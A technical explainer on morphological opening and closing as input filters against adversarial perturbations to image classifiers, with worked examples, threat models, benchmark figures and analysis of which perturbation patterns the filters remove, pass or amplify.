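# Morphological opening and closing as input filters against adversarial perturbations

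## Adversarial perturbations, input filters and what attackers know

Morphological opening and closing are image filters that delete details smaller than a chosen shape, such as a square three pixels wide. Opening deletes bright details, and closing deletes dark ones. An attacker can make an image classifier fail by adding small bright and dark changes to a picture, so researchers have tried using both filters to remove those changes before the picture reaches the classifier. How well this works depends a great deal on what the attacker knows about the filters.

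An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes the pixel values of an image and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. A final step usually turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Most tests in this field use one of two photo collections, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and colour images of 32×32 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger images, which networks typically read at 224×224. Each colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue) from 0 to 255, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet image at that size is a list of 150,528.

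An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The altered image is an adversarial example, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines by two conditions: the image is close to the original under some measure of distance, and the classifier assigns it a class other than the true one. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose beforehand. The type of attack affects the success rates measured on ImageNet, because its classes include many breeds of dog. An untargeted attack that turns a German shepherd into a Doberman counts as a success, even though the mistake is minor. Athalye and colleagues therefore used targeted attacks on ImageNet.

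### How large a perturbation is

The attacker works within a perturbation budget, the largest change that the rules of the test allow. Researchers measure this change with one of several norms, each of which reduces thousands of pixel changes to one number.

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker shifts some values by 3 and others by 8, the norm is 8, however many values changed. The attacker's budget, written e, is the limit on this norm. Networks usually rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so papers write a budget of 8 levels as 8/255, or roughly 0.031. The usual test budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

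The L2 norm measures the overall size of a perturbation as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing 100 values by 10 levels each gives √(100 × 10²) = 100, and so does changing one value by 100. A common L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 127.5 levels. An attacker could use it to shift every value in the image by about 2.3 levels, or to change a single value by half the full range. Some papers give the L2 norm relative to the image. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) divides the L2 norm of the perturbation by that of the original image, so 0.06 means that the perturbation's norm is 6% of the image's.

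The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. Turning five black pixels white has an L0 size of 5 and an L-infinity size of 255.

None of these norms depends on where the changed pixels are. Suppose 100 pixels of a flat grey image are brightened by 10 levels, either as scattered dots or as one solid 10×10 block. The L-infinity, L2 and L0 sizes are 10, 100 and 100 in both cases, but a 3×3 opening removes the dots and leaves the block unchanged. The budget that researchers use to compare defences therefore doesn't measure the spatial arrangement that opening and closing act on.

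### Finding the perturbation

Random noise within these budgets rarely fools a good classifier. Attackers do much better by using the network's gradient. Training a network requires a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and a way of computing how the loss responds to each weight. The same computation also gives the response of the loss to each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses that information once:

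x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ L holds one number per pixel value, positive where increasing that value would raise the loss and negative where decreasing it would. FGSM uses only the sign of each number and shifts the pixel value in that direction by the full budget e. With e = 8, a pixel value of 120 becomes 128 or 112. Each change alone barely raises the loss, but the effects of thousands of them add up.

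The gradient is accurate only near the starting image, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the general rule, which for the L-infinity norm becomes:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ L(xᵢ, y)))

The step size is α, and Proj clips every value back to within e of the original. The attack starts from a random point inside the budget. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses typical default settings of a 8/255 budget, 2/255 steps and 100 iterations. With these settings, a pixel value that began at 120 can cross its permitted range of 112 to 128 in eight steps, leaving most of the 100 iterations for changing direction as the rest of the image changes. A third family of attacks,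 named after Carlini and Wagner, drops the fixed budget and searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

A defence's measured robustness can depend on the attack used to test it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes a network trained to resist FGSM alone at 8/255. It correctly classified 84.89% of clean CIFAR-10 images but 0.00% of images perturbed by stronger attacks. Testing with PGD can also overstate robustness. Another network in the same experiments scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

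AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. Three of the attacks use gradients, and two of these are refined versions of PGD. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out.

Such tests measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. It is close to zero for networks without any defence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% robust accuracy.

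### What the attacker knows

An unaware attacker knows the classifier's design and weights but doesn't know that a filter processes its input. They compute the perturbation against the classifier alone, then send the result to the filtered system. Guo and colleagues call this setting "gray-box". It is the easiest test for a filter because the attacker has fitted the perturbation to pixel values that the filter then changes.

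A query-only attacker has no access to the model's weights and works by submitting images, observing the outputs and adjusting the images. Some of these attacks need the class scores, and others need only the final label. A filter inside the system processes every query, so the attacker adapts to it through trial and error even without knowing it is there. Less knowledge doesn't always mean a weaker attack. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence from 2020, deliberately disrupted the network's gradients. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists its robust accuracy as 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after one run of a PGD variant and thirty runs of the gradient-free Square Attack.

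A white-box adaptive attacker knows the network, its weights and the filter, including the filter's size and shape, and designs the perturbation to work after filtering. If the defence is randomised, the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome of a particular draw.

Researchers judge a security claim against this last attacker, partly because of Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Keeping an opening or closing filter secret would also add little protection, because a defender can choose among only a few shapes and sizes, and an attacker who suspects a filter can prepare for all of them.

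Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a model without the defence. Nearly all of these defences had already survived some adaptive attack by their own designers, but those attacks were often borrowed from work on an earlier defence and poorly matched to the new one. Athalye and colleagues also point out that a defender must show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

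Tests with unaware attackers are still useful for ruling out filters. An adaptive attacker can always use the unaware attacker's perturbation, so a filter that fails against the unaware attacker also fails against the adaptive one. Passing the test shows that the filter disrupts perturbations made without it in mind, which is interesting as image processing but is weak evidence of security.

### Putting a filter in front

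An input filter g cleans an image x before the classifier h processes it, so the defended system computes h(g(x)) instead of h(x). Guo and colleagues call such defences model-agnostic because g needs no information about h. They say a good one should remove the perturbation, keep enough of the image for correct classification, and still work when the attacker knows about it. The first two requirements conflict because fine texture and thin lines in a photograph, like the perturbation, are small bright and dark details.

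Opening appeals to engineers because it takes little computation and can be added to an existing network. A 3×3 opening takes the minimum of nine values at each position and then the maximum of nine, which requires about 16 comparisons per value. For a 224×224 colour image, that is roughly 2.4 million comparisons, a tiny fraction of the arithmetic in a modern classifier. The filter has no weights to train, and the engineer doesn't need to have built the network or be able to inspect it. If filtering reduces accuracy on clean images too much, the engineer can retrain the network on filtered images. JPEG compression, coarser colour levels and the median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) have attracted researchers for the same reasons, and early tests against attackers who were unaware of the filtering were partly successful. However, Guo and colleagues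 wrote in 2017 that none of the simple filters that came before their own work had proved very effective, and that such methods seemed too simple to remove enough of the perturbation.

### Adversarial training as the yardstick

Adversarial training is the defence that any filter has to measure up to. An attack such as PGD perturbs each batch of training images, and the network learns to classify the perturbed versions correctly. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that this takes 3 to 30 times as much compute as ordinary training. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

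On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, an ordinary network on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The top-ranked network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with 300 million synthetic images and described it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. When Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that the network got wrong, people misclassified many of them too. Some perturbations of this size apparently make the image hard even for people to classify, so the gap between clean and robust accuracy may overstate the network's weakness.

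Bunzel reports that the top RobustBench entry for ImageNet at 4/255 has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. Outside the leaderboard, Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, apparently the best figure so far, with 83.9% clean accuracy.

The leaderboard entry MeanSparse is relevant to input filters because, like a filter, it can be added to a network after training, although it acts inside the network and not on the image. Adding it to the model with 73.71% robust accuracy seemed to raise that figure to 75.28% under AutoAttack. Evaluators then reran the attack with BPDA, which replaces a hard-to-differentiate operation with a smooth function when computing gradients. Robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without MeanSparse.

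## How erosion, dilation, opening and closing work on an image

Opening and closing belong to mathematical morphology, a branch of image analysis that Georges Matheron and Jean Serra began in the 1960s. *Morphological Signal and Image Processing* (Maragos, 1999) reports that the field's first users studied pictures of geological and biological specimens. The early filters worked on black-and-white images, and researchers extended them to grey levels in the 1970s.

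Every morphological filter compares the image with a structuring element, a small set of pixel positions such as a 3×3 square, a cross of five pixels or a short line. Input filters normally use flat elements, which only select a group of pixels. A non-flat element also adds or subtracts a fixed amount at each position.

Erosion places the structuring element on each pixel in turn and replaces that pixel with the darkest value under the element. Dilation uses the brightest value instead. Erosion therefore shrinks bright regions and widens dark ones, and dilation does the opposite. Opening is an erosion followed by a dilation with the same element, and closing applies the two in reverse order.

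Let x(p) be the value of image x at position p, and let B be the set of offsets that make up the structuring element. For a horizontal element three pixels long, B contains −1, 0 and 1.

Erosion: E(x)(p) = min of x(p + b) over all b in B

Dilation: D(x)(p) = max of x(p − b) over all b in B

Opening: O(x) = D(E(x))

Closing: C(x) = E(D(x))

The opposite signs in E and D matter when the element has no central pixel, as with a 2×2 square. Erosion then shifts the image slightly to one side, and dilation shifts it back. The textbook chapter *Binary Opening and Closing* notes that the choice of centre affects erosion and dilation but not opening or closing.

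### Which brightness a pixel keeps

The two-step definition is easy to program, but a second form makes it easier to predict what the filter will do. After the erosion, each position holds the darkest value under one placement of the element. The dilation then gives each pixel the highest of these values among all the placements that cover it:

O(x)(p) = max, over all placements S that cover p, of the minimum of x on S

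After opening, a pixel keeps brightness t only if some placement of the structuring element covers it and every value under that placement is at least t. The pixel can be anywhere within the placement. For example, a pixel in the corner of a bright 3×3 block keeps its brightness because a 3×3 element fits exactly over the block.

Closing follows the same rule with bright and dark exchanged:

C(x)(p) = min, over all placements S that cover p, of the maximum of x on S

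After closing, a pixel's value stays at or below t only if some placement of the structuring element covers the pixel and every value under that placement is at most t. If the element is asymmetric, closing uses the element rotated by 180 degrees.

Three placements of a three-pixel element cover any given pixel, so opening takes the largest of three minima, and the result depends on five input pixels. Nine placements of a 3×3 square cover a pixel, and the result depends on a 5×5 neighbourhood. Maragos also gives an equivalent formula for the three-pixel opening. If five neighbouring values are a, b, c, d and e, the new value of the middle pixel is

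min( c, max(a, d), max(b, d), max(b, e) )

The output cannot exceed the pixel's own value, c. The other three terms lower a bright pixel unless it belongs to a run of at least three bright pixels.

Opening a grey image is equivalent to opening a stack of black-and-white images, one for each grey level t. The image for level t marks every pixel with a value of at least t. Opening this image keeps a marked pixel only if the element can cover it without also covering an unmarked one. Each pixel's output value is the highest level at which it is still marked. Maragos shows that this procedure produces exactly the grey-level opening, and that it also works for closing and the median filter.

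The stack of thresholded images shows why high contrast doesn't protect a small detail from opening. On a flat background, a 3×3 opening completely removes an isolated bright pixel, whether it is 1 or 150 levels brighter than its surroundings.

### A worked example

The table shows what a three-pixel element does to a row with one bright pixel and one dark pixel. At the ends of the row, each minimum or maximum uses only the pixels that exist.

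| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Erosion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Opening (erosion, then dilation) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dilation | 100 | 100 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
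| Closing (dilation, then erosion) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The erosion removes the 160, because every placement that covers pixel 4 also covers a 100. It also spreads the 40 over pixels 7, 8 and 9. The dilation can't restore the 160, since that value no longer appears in the row. Pixels 7 and 9 each have a neighbour with the value 100, so the dilation returns them to 100, while pixel 8 has a 40 on both sides and stays at 40. Opening therefore removes the bright pixel and leaves the dark one unchanged.

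Closing dilates the image first, which fills in the 40 and spreads the 160 over three pixels. The erosion then shrinks the 160 back to its original width.

### Why erosion or dilation alone moves edges

Erosion alone would delete the bright pixel too, but it would also change the size of everything else in the picture. Consider an edge between a dark and a bright region:

50 50 50 50 200 200 200 200

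A three-pixel erosion turns the first 200 into a 50, so the edge moves one pixel to the right. A dilation of the original row turns the last 50 into a 200, so the edge moves one pixel to the left. In a photograph, a 3×3 erosion would make every bright object two pixels narrower and two pixels shorter. Opening avoids this shrinkage because its dilation moves the edge back. In this example, opening returns the original row.

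Opening leaves a bright shape unchanged only if copies of the structuring element can fill it without sticking out. *Binary Opening and Closing* illustrates this with a rectangle. Opening with a disk rounds off the corners, because the disk doesn't fit into them. Opening with a small square leaves the rectangle intact if their sides are parallel.

A 3×3 opening deletes a bright line one pixel wide, however long the line is, because no 3×3 square fits inside it. A horizontal element three pixels long would keep a horizontal line and delete a vertical one. For images with lines in many directions, Maragos describes the radial opening, which opens the image with line segments at several angles and keeps the brightest result at each pixel.

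Opening an image with a 5×5 square never leaves a pixel brighter than opening it with a 3×3 square would. Copies of the 3×3 square can fill the 5×5 square, so wherever the larger square fits, the smaller one fits too.

### Properties of the four operations

All four operations preserve order. If no pixel of one image is brighter than the same pixel of another, this is still true after filtering both the same way, because raising some values can't lower a minimum or a maximum.

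They also commute with adding a constant. Brightening every pixel by 10 levels and then filtering gives the same result as filtering first and then brightening, provided no value hits the limits of 0 and 255. If the attacker changes no value by more than e, the attacked image lies between x − e and x + e, so these two properties together keep the filtered version between g(x) − e and g(x) + e. The filter can't increase the largest change to any single value, although it can increase the number of values that change.

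Opening never brightens a pixel, and closing never darkens one. The minimum over any placement of the structuring element that covers a pixel can't exceed that pixel's value, and the maximum can't fall below it. Opening alone can therefore correct only the bright changes in a perturbation, and closing alone only the dark ones. Opening also makes a clean photograph slightly darker overall, and closing makes it slightly brighter.

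The two filters are mirror images of each other. For a symmetric element,

C(x) = 255 − O(255 − x)

so closing a photograph gives the same result as opening its negative and inverting the outcome. In the negative of the worked example, the background is 155 and the dark pixel becomes a bright one with the value 215. Opening lowers it to 155, which becomes 100 after inversion. Anything proved about opening and bright details therefore also holds for closing and dark details.

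Applying opening or closing a second time changes nothing. Suppose a pixel has the value t after a first opening. Then the pixel lies under some placement of the structuring element where every original value was at least t. All the pixels under that placement still have values of at least t after the first opening, so a second opening can't lower the pixel below t. It can't raise the pixel either, because opening never brightens.

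Opening leaves an already opened image unchanged, so running the same opening twice has no further effect. An image that opening leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. An image is a fixed point if, for every pixel, some placement of the structuring element covers that pixel and contains none darker than it. If an attacker produces such an image, the filter leaves the perturbation intact.

Many other image operations lack this property. Repeated erosion keeps shrinking bright regions until every pixel has the image's darkest value, and repeated averaging keeps blurring. Angulo (2026) shows in *Lattice Theory and Algebraic Models for Deep Convolutional Learning* that the standard block of an image classifier lacks it too. That block consists of a convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring pixels), a step that sets negative values to zero, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value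 in each small window. Max-pooling is a dilation that returns its results on a coarser grid.

### Using both filters, and filtering colour

To remove bright and dark details alike, engineers apply one filter after the other. In the worked example the order makes no difference, and both orders return 100 everywhere. It does matter when small details lie close together, as in this row:

100 100 100 140 100 140 100 100 100

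With a three-pixel element, opening first deletes both bright pixels, and the closing that follows finds nothing to change. The result is 100 everywhere. Closing first fills the gap between the bright pixels, which creates a run of three with the value 140. The element fits inside that run, so the opening that follows keeps it:

100 100 100 140 140 140 100 100 100

Opening first has erased the two bright dots, while closing first has joined them into a bar. For any row of finite length, Maragos and Schafer's results in *Morphological Filters-Part II* imply that opening first never gives a brighter value than closing first. They also note that repeating either combination changes nothing further. Either combination can brighten or darken a pixel, because closing can brighten and opening can darken.

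Filters usually treat the red, green and blue channels of a colour image as three separate grey images. The documentation of the software library OpenCV specifies this behaviour for *cv.morphologyEx*, its function for opening and closing. Filtering the channels separately can produce colours that were not in the original. Suppose a single brownish-orange pixel, with red 160, green 100 and blue 40, lies on a grey background where all three channels are 100. A 3×3 opening lowers the red value to 100 and leaves the blue value at 40, so the pixel turns olive. A closing of the original instead raises the blue value to 100 and leaves the red value at 160, so the pixel turns reddish. Applying both filters in sequence turns it grey.

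### How they differ from mean and median filters

A mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. With a window of three pixels, the row from the worked example becomes

100 100 120 120 120 100 80 80 80 100 100

The mean filter has spread the bright and dark pixels over their neighbours without removing them. The 60 levels of extra brightness at pixel 4 are now 20 levels at each of three pixels. The filter also blurs edges, turning the step from 50 to 200 into 50, 100, 150, 200. A Gaussian blur, which gives nearby pixels more weight than distant ones, has the same weakness. Opening and closing do not blur or shift edges in this way, and Maragos considers this their main advantage over Gaussian smoothing.

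A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its window instead of the average. With the same three-pixel window, it turns every pixel in the example row into 100, and it leaves the step edge intact. In these examples it acts like an opening and a closing combined, but it can't treat bright and dark details differently.

Maragos and Schafer worked out the precise relation between the median filter and opening and closing for a single row of pixels. They compared an element of n + 1 pixels with a median window of 2n + 1 pixels, so a three-pixel element corresponds to a five-pixel median. With these sizes, the median always lies between the opening and the closing. The median leaves a finite row unchanged exactly when opening and closing both leave it unchanged. This second result fails for infinite rows. If a row alternates forever between two values, the five-pixel median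 leaves it unchanged, but the three-pixel opening lowers every pixel to the lower value and the closing raises every pixel to the higher one.

For square windows in two dimensions, even the first result fails. A 3×3 opening leaves a bright 3×3 block on a dark background unchanged. With a 3×3 median, the window centred on a corner of the block contains four bright pixels and five dark ones, so the corner turns dark and the block becomes a cross. A second pass reduces the cross to its central pixel, and a third removes that pixel. The median can therefore remove bright details that an opening of the same size keeps. Results measured with a median filter are useful evidence about opening and closing, but they don't necessarily apply to them.

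Maragos and Schafer also compared the filters on a 256×256 grey image with salt-and-pepper noise, which gave each pixel a 10% chance of being set to a very bright or very dark value. Converted from the decibel figures they report, the root-mean-square error was about 45 grey levels before filtering. A 2×2 opening reduced it to about 27, and a closing after that reduced it to 13. A 3×3 median filter reduced it to 9. The median cleaned this image best, but this noise makes large changes to scattered pixels, whereas an adversarial perturbation within the usual budgets makes small changes to most of the image.

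Opening and closing can also take less computation than a median filter. For a row of pixels and a three-pixel element, opening followed by closing takes eight comparisons per pixel. Maragos and Schafer give a figure of four to ten for the corresponding five-pixel median with a simple sorting method, and the upper figure grows with the square of the window size. Faster median algorithms exist, but their code is more complicated.

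### Opening and closing of decision regions

Research on adversarial training uses the same terms for operations on the classifier itself. A two-class classifier divides the space of all possible images into a region A, where it outputs 1, and the rest, where it outputs 0. Opening A changes the classifier's outputs, not the images, so theorems about opening A give no guarantee for a classifier that receives opened images.

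*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) defines the dilation of a set A of inputs as all inputs closer than e to A, and the erosion as all inputs at least e away from everything outside A. The structuring element is now a ball whose radius e is the attacker's budget. Opening removes the parts of A that are too thin to hold such a ball, and closing fills in the parts of the outside that are too thin to hold one.

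They prove that neither operation increases the adversarial risk, the probability that an attacker with budget e can cause a wrong answer. When opening removes part of A, every input in that part lies within e of the boundary. An attacker could already push any class-1 image there out of A, so the classifier loses no robust answers. Class-0 images nearby may become safe, because the attacker can no longer push them into the removed part.

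Opening or closing the best possible region against this attacker therefore gives an equally good region, and every region between the opened and closed versions is equally good too. Bungert and colleagues use this to show that, when Euclidean distance measures the perturbation, at least one optimal classifier has a smooth boundary. Opening and closing alone can't produce that boundary, and the paper gives an example in which applying both still leaves parts of the region too thin for the ball.

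Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, use the result to measure how far robustness moves a decision boundary. They compare the optimal robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate when nobody attacks. Under certain conditions on the data, the distance between the two classifiers' regions is at most proportional to e if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth, and to √e if it may have corners. An earlier bound by two of them was proportional to e^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that expression hardly shrinks as e gets smaller and is still above 0.99 at e = 0.01.

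## What each filter size removes, lets through and amplifies

The effect of an opening or closing on a perturbation depends on how the attacker arranges the changes, the size of the structuring element and the underlying image. Four simple patterns show the range of outcomes: isolated spots, dense random changes, changes on a steep brightness ramp, and a sparse regular grid. A real perturbation mixes them. The figures for these patterns are calculated from the filter definitions, not measured on attacked photographs, and use a budget of e = 8 levels unless stated otherwise.

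### Isolated spots and the measurement of detail by size

On a flat background, a k×k opening deletes every bright spot that can't contain a k×k square. For a rectangular spot, only the shorter side matters. A 2×2 opening deletes spots one pixel wide, a 3×3 opening those up to two pixels wide, and a 5×5 opening those up to four. A 3×3 opening therefore deletes a bright 2×50 bar of 100 pixels but keeps a 3×3 block of nine. A 3×3 median would keep most of the bar, because six of the nine pixels are bright in a window centred on any bar pixel away from the ends. A closing deletes dark spots up to the same width as an opening of the same size deletes bright ones.

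Anguelov and Plaskitt (2007), in *A Class of LULU Operators on Multi-Dimensional Arrays*, define variants of opening and closing that count pixels instead of fitting a shape. Their version of opening removes every connected bright region of n pixels or fewer, whatever its shape. They prove that it returns an image unchanged exactly when the image has no such region. With n = 8, this filter would keep the 3×3 block, as the ordinary opening does, but it would also keep the bar and any thin line longer than eight pixels. The ordinary opening therefore removes more thin lines, whether they belong to the perturbation or to the photograph.

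Georges Matheron used the dependence on width to measure images, a method known as granulometry. It imitates sieving sand or gravel through meshes of different sizes. The user opens an image with squares of increasing size and records how much brightness remains after each one. The brightness lost between one size and the next is the amount of bright detail of that width.

Suppose a perturbation brightens 152 pixels on a flat background: 40 single pixels, ten 2×2 blocks, four 3×3 blocks and one 6×6 block, all well apart. A 2×2 opening leaves 112 bright pixels, a 3×3 opening leaves 72, and a 4×4 or 5×5 opening leaves only the 36 in the largest block. In *Pattern Spectrum and Multiscale Shape Representation*, Maragos (1989) plots such losses against size, much as a Fourier spectrum plots signal strength against frequency. He measures dark details with closings and plots them at negative sizes.

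Chained openings also behave like sieves. Opening an image with a 3×3 square and then a 5×5 square gives the same result as the 5×5 opening alone, so adding a smaller opening to a larger one has no effect.

Subtracting the opened image from the original shows what the filter removed. Nogueira, Chanussot and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to Deep Morphological Networks*, describe this operation, the white top-hat, as a way to extract small bright details. The top-hat of an attacked photograph contains the narrow spots of the perturbation, but also the photograph's own highlights and fine lines, which the classifier may need.

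### Dense random changes on a flat region

Most attacks under an L-infinity budget change nearly every pixel, so the changed pixels are not isolated. A simple model is a flat grey region of value 128 in which each pixel independently becomes 136 or 120 with equal probability.

After a 3×3 opening, a pixel keeps the value 136 only if at least one of the nine 3×3 squares that cover it contains nothing but 136s. The chance of this is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, for each square, so the pixel's chance of keeping 136 is at most 9/512, or about 1.8%. More than 98% of the pixels end at 120.

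For the 2×2 opening, Anguelov, Butler and colleagues (2010), in *Calculating the output distribution of stack filters that are erosion-dilation cascades*, worked out the exact probability. If each pixel is bright with probability q, independently of the others, the share that is still bright after the opening is

4q⁴ − 4q⁶ − 2q⁷ + 4q⁸ − q⁹

Each pixel lies in four 2×2 squares, and all four pixels of a square must be bright for it to count, which gives the first term. The other terms correct for cases in which several squares are bright at once. Two squares offset by one pixel horizontally or vertically cover six pixels together, two offset diagonally cover seven, three cover eight and all four cover nine. With q = 1/2 the result is 95/512, or 18.6%. A 5×5 opening leaves fewer than one pixel in a million at 136.

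Elements with fewer pixels remove less. A horizontal line of three pixels leaves 25% of the pixels bright. An L-shaped element of three pixels leaves 28.9% bright, according to a formula for that shape in Koskinen and Astola's *Asymptotic Behavior of Morphological Filters*.

The 3×3 opening thus turns a fine texture into an almost uniform grey, eight levels darker than the original. The perturbation is no smaller by the usual norms, since every pixel still differs from its original value by 8, but the classifier may react quite differently. Near the original image, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change. FGSM chooses the sign of each change so that every term of this sum is positive. After the opening, nearly every change is −8, so the positive and negative entries of the gradient mostly cancel, unless the network is sensitive to overall brightness.

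Closing does the opposite and leaves the region almost uniformly at 136. Koskinen and Astola prove that opening and closing shift the average brightness by equal amounts in opposite directions for any noise distributed symmetrically about its mean. In this example, the 2×2 filters shift it by about 5 levels and the 3×3 filters by more than 7.7.

Running the other filter afterwards barely corrects the shift. For a single row and a three-pixel element, the formulas of Anguelov and colleagues give 25% bright pixels after opening and 26.6% after the closing that follows. If closing comes first, 73.4% are bright after both filters. Whether the region comes out too dark or too bright therefore depends on which filter runs first.

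A 3×3 median has no such bias and leaves about half the pixels at 136 and half at 120. No pixel returns to 128, because the median of nine values that are all 136 or 120 is also 136 or 120. The filter merges the fine texture into larger blotches.

### Why gradient-made perturbations are not random signs

An attacker computes each sign from the gradient, and the gradients at neighbouring pixels are related because the first layer of a typical image classifier slides small patterns of weights over the picture. Computing the gradient involves working backwards through the same patterns, so the gradient at the pixels is a sum of overlapping copies of them.

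Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, trained a convolutional network with nine hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and computed an adversarial perturbation for every test image. They then measured how the correlation between the changes at two pixels depends on the distance between them. The changes at nearby pixels were correlated, but the correlation faded within a short distance, much faster than it does in the photographs themselves. FGSM and PGD produced almost identical correlations. Roth and colleagues concluded that an ordinary network gives too much weight to small-scale patterns.

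The spatial frequencies in a perturbation also carry information about the network. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) attacks eleven networks with PGD and uses the frequencies in the perturbations to infer which frequencies each network relies on. Independent random signs could not be used this way, because they would have the same average strength at every frequency.

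An opening removes fewer bright changes when neighbouring pixels' changes are correlated, because the changes form clumps that are more likely to contain the structuring element. In a row of independent random signs, a three-pixel opening leaves 25% of all pixels at +e, half of those that started there. If each pixel instead has an 80% chance of sharing its neighbour's sign, the opening leaves 45% at +e and removes only about a tenth of the bright changes. If the signs come in solid 3×3 tiles, a 3×3 opening removes none of the bright changes.

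The 98% figure therefore probably overstates how thoroughly a 3×3 opening flattens a real perturbation. The correlations that Roth and colleagues measured are short, so a large enough square should still break up most clumps. However, they did not count how often a whole square of pixels changes in the same direction.

### Steep ramps let the perturbation through

The image underneath matters as much as the signs. Consider a region where each step to the right and each step down raises the brightness by more than 2e. The attacker can narrow the gap between two neighbours by at most 2e, by brightening the darker one by e and darkening the brighter one by e. The attacked region therefore still rises in both directions, whatever signs the attacker chose. One row of such a ramp might look like this before and after the attack:

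40 60 80 100 120

48 52 88 92 128

The steps are now uneven, but no pixel is darker than the one to its left.

Opening and closing both leave this region unchanged. In an opening, each pixel can be the top left corner of a square. All the other pixels in that square lie to the right, below or both, so they are brighter, and the pixel keeps its value. In a closing, each pixel can be the bottom right corner of a square, where all the others are darker, so it again keeps its value. This holds for every size of square, provided that the squares fit inside the ramp. The whole perturbation therefore passes through 2×2, 3×3 and 5×5 filters, and through any sequence of them.

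Anguelov and colleagues describe the same property in general form for a single row of pixels. The rows that both opening and closing leave unchanged are those that only rise or only fall within each short stretch. Both filters therefore preserve an uneven rise as well as a smooth one.

Such ramps must be small. With e = 8, the brightness must climb more than 16 levels per pixel in each direction, and the range from 0 to 255 allows only 15 such steps, so the largest possible ramp is 8×8 pixels. At the usual ImageNet budget of 4 levels, it can be 16×16. Slopes this steep occur at slightly blurred edges and in strong texture, but not in a clear sky. The filters therefore tend to flatten perturbations in smooth regions and pass them near edges, which often matter more for recognising the object. A smaller budget makes this worse for the defender, because perturbations can then pass through on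 gentler slopes too.

A 3×3 median disrupts the perturbation more. On a ramp with equal slopes in both directions, three pixels in the window are always darker than the centre and three are always brighter. The median is therefore the middle value of the remaining three, the centre and its two neighbours on one diagonal, which all had the same value before the attack. If their changes have random signs, the centre's change differs from both neighbours' in a quarter of cases, and the median replaces it with theirs. The other three quarters of the pixels keep the values the attacker gave them.

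### Sparse grids that the filter spreads

Opening can also enlarge a perturbation. Suppose an attacker lowers every third pixel in every third row of the same flat region from 128 to 120, changing only one pixel in nine. Every 3×3 square in the region now contains exactly one 120, so the erosion gives 120 everywhere. The dilation that follows leaves these values unchanged, so the opening darkens the whole region by 8 levels.

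The same thing happens with a k×k opening and dark pixels spaced k apart. The attacker changes one pixel in k², which is 25% of the pixels for a 2×2 filter, 11% for a 3×3 filter and 4% for a 5×5 filter. After the opening, every pixel in the region has changed. In a region of N pixels, the opening multiplies the perturbation's L2 norm by k, from e√N/k to e√N, and its L0 size by k².

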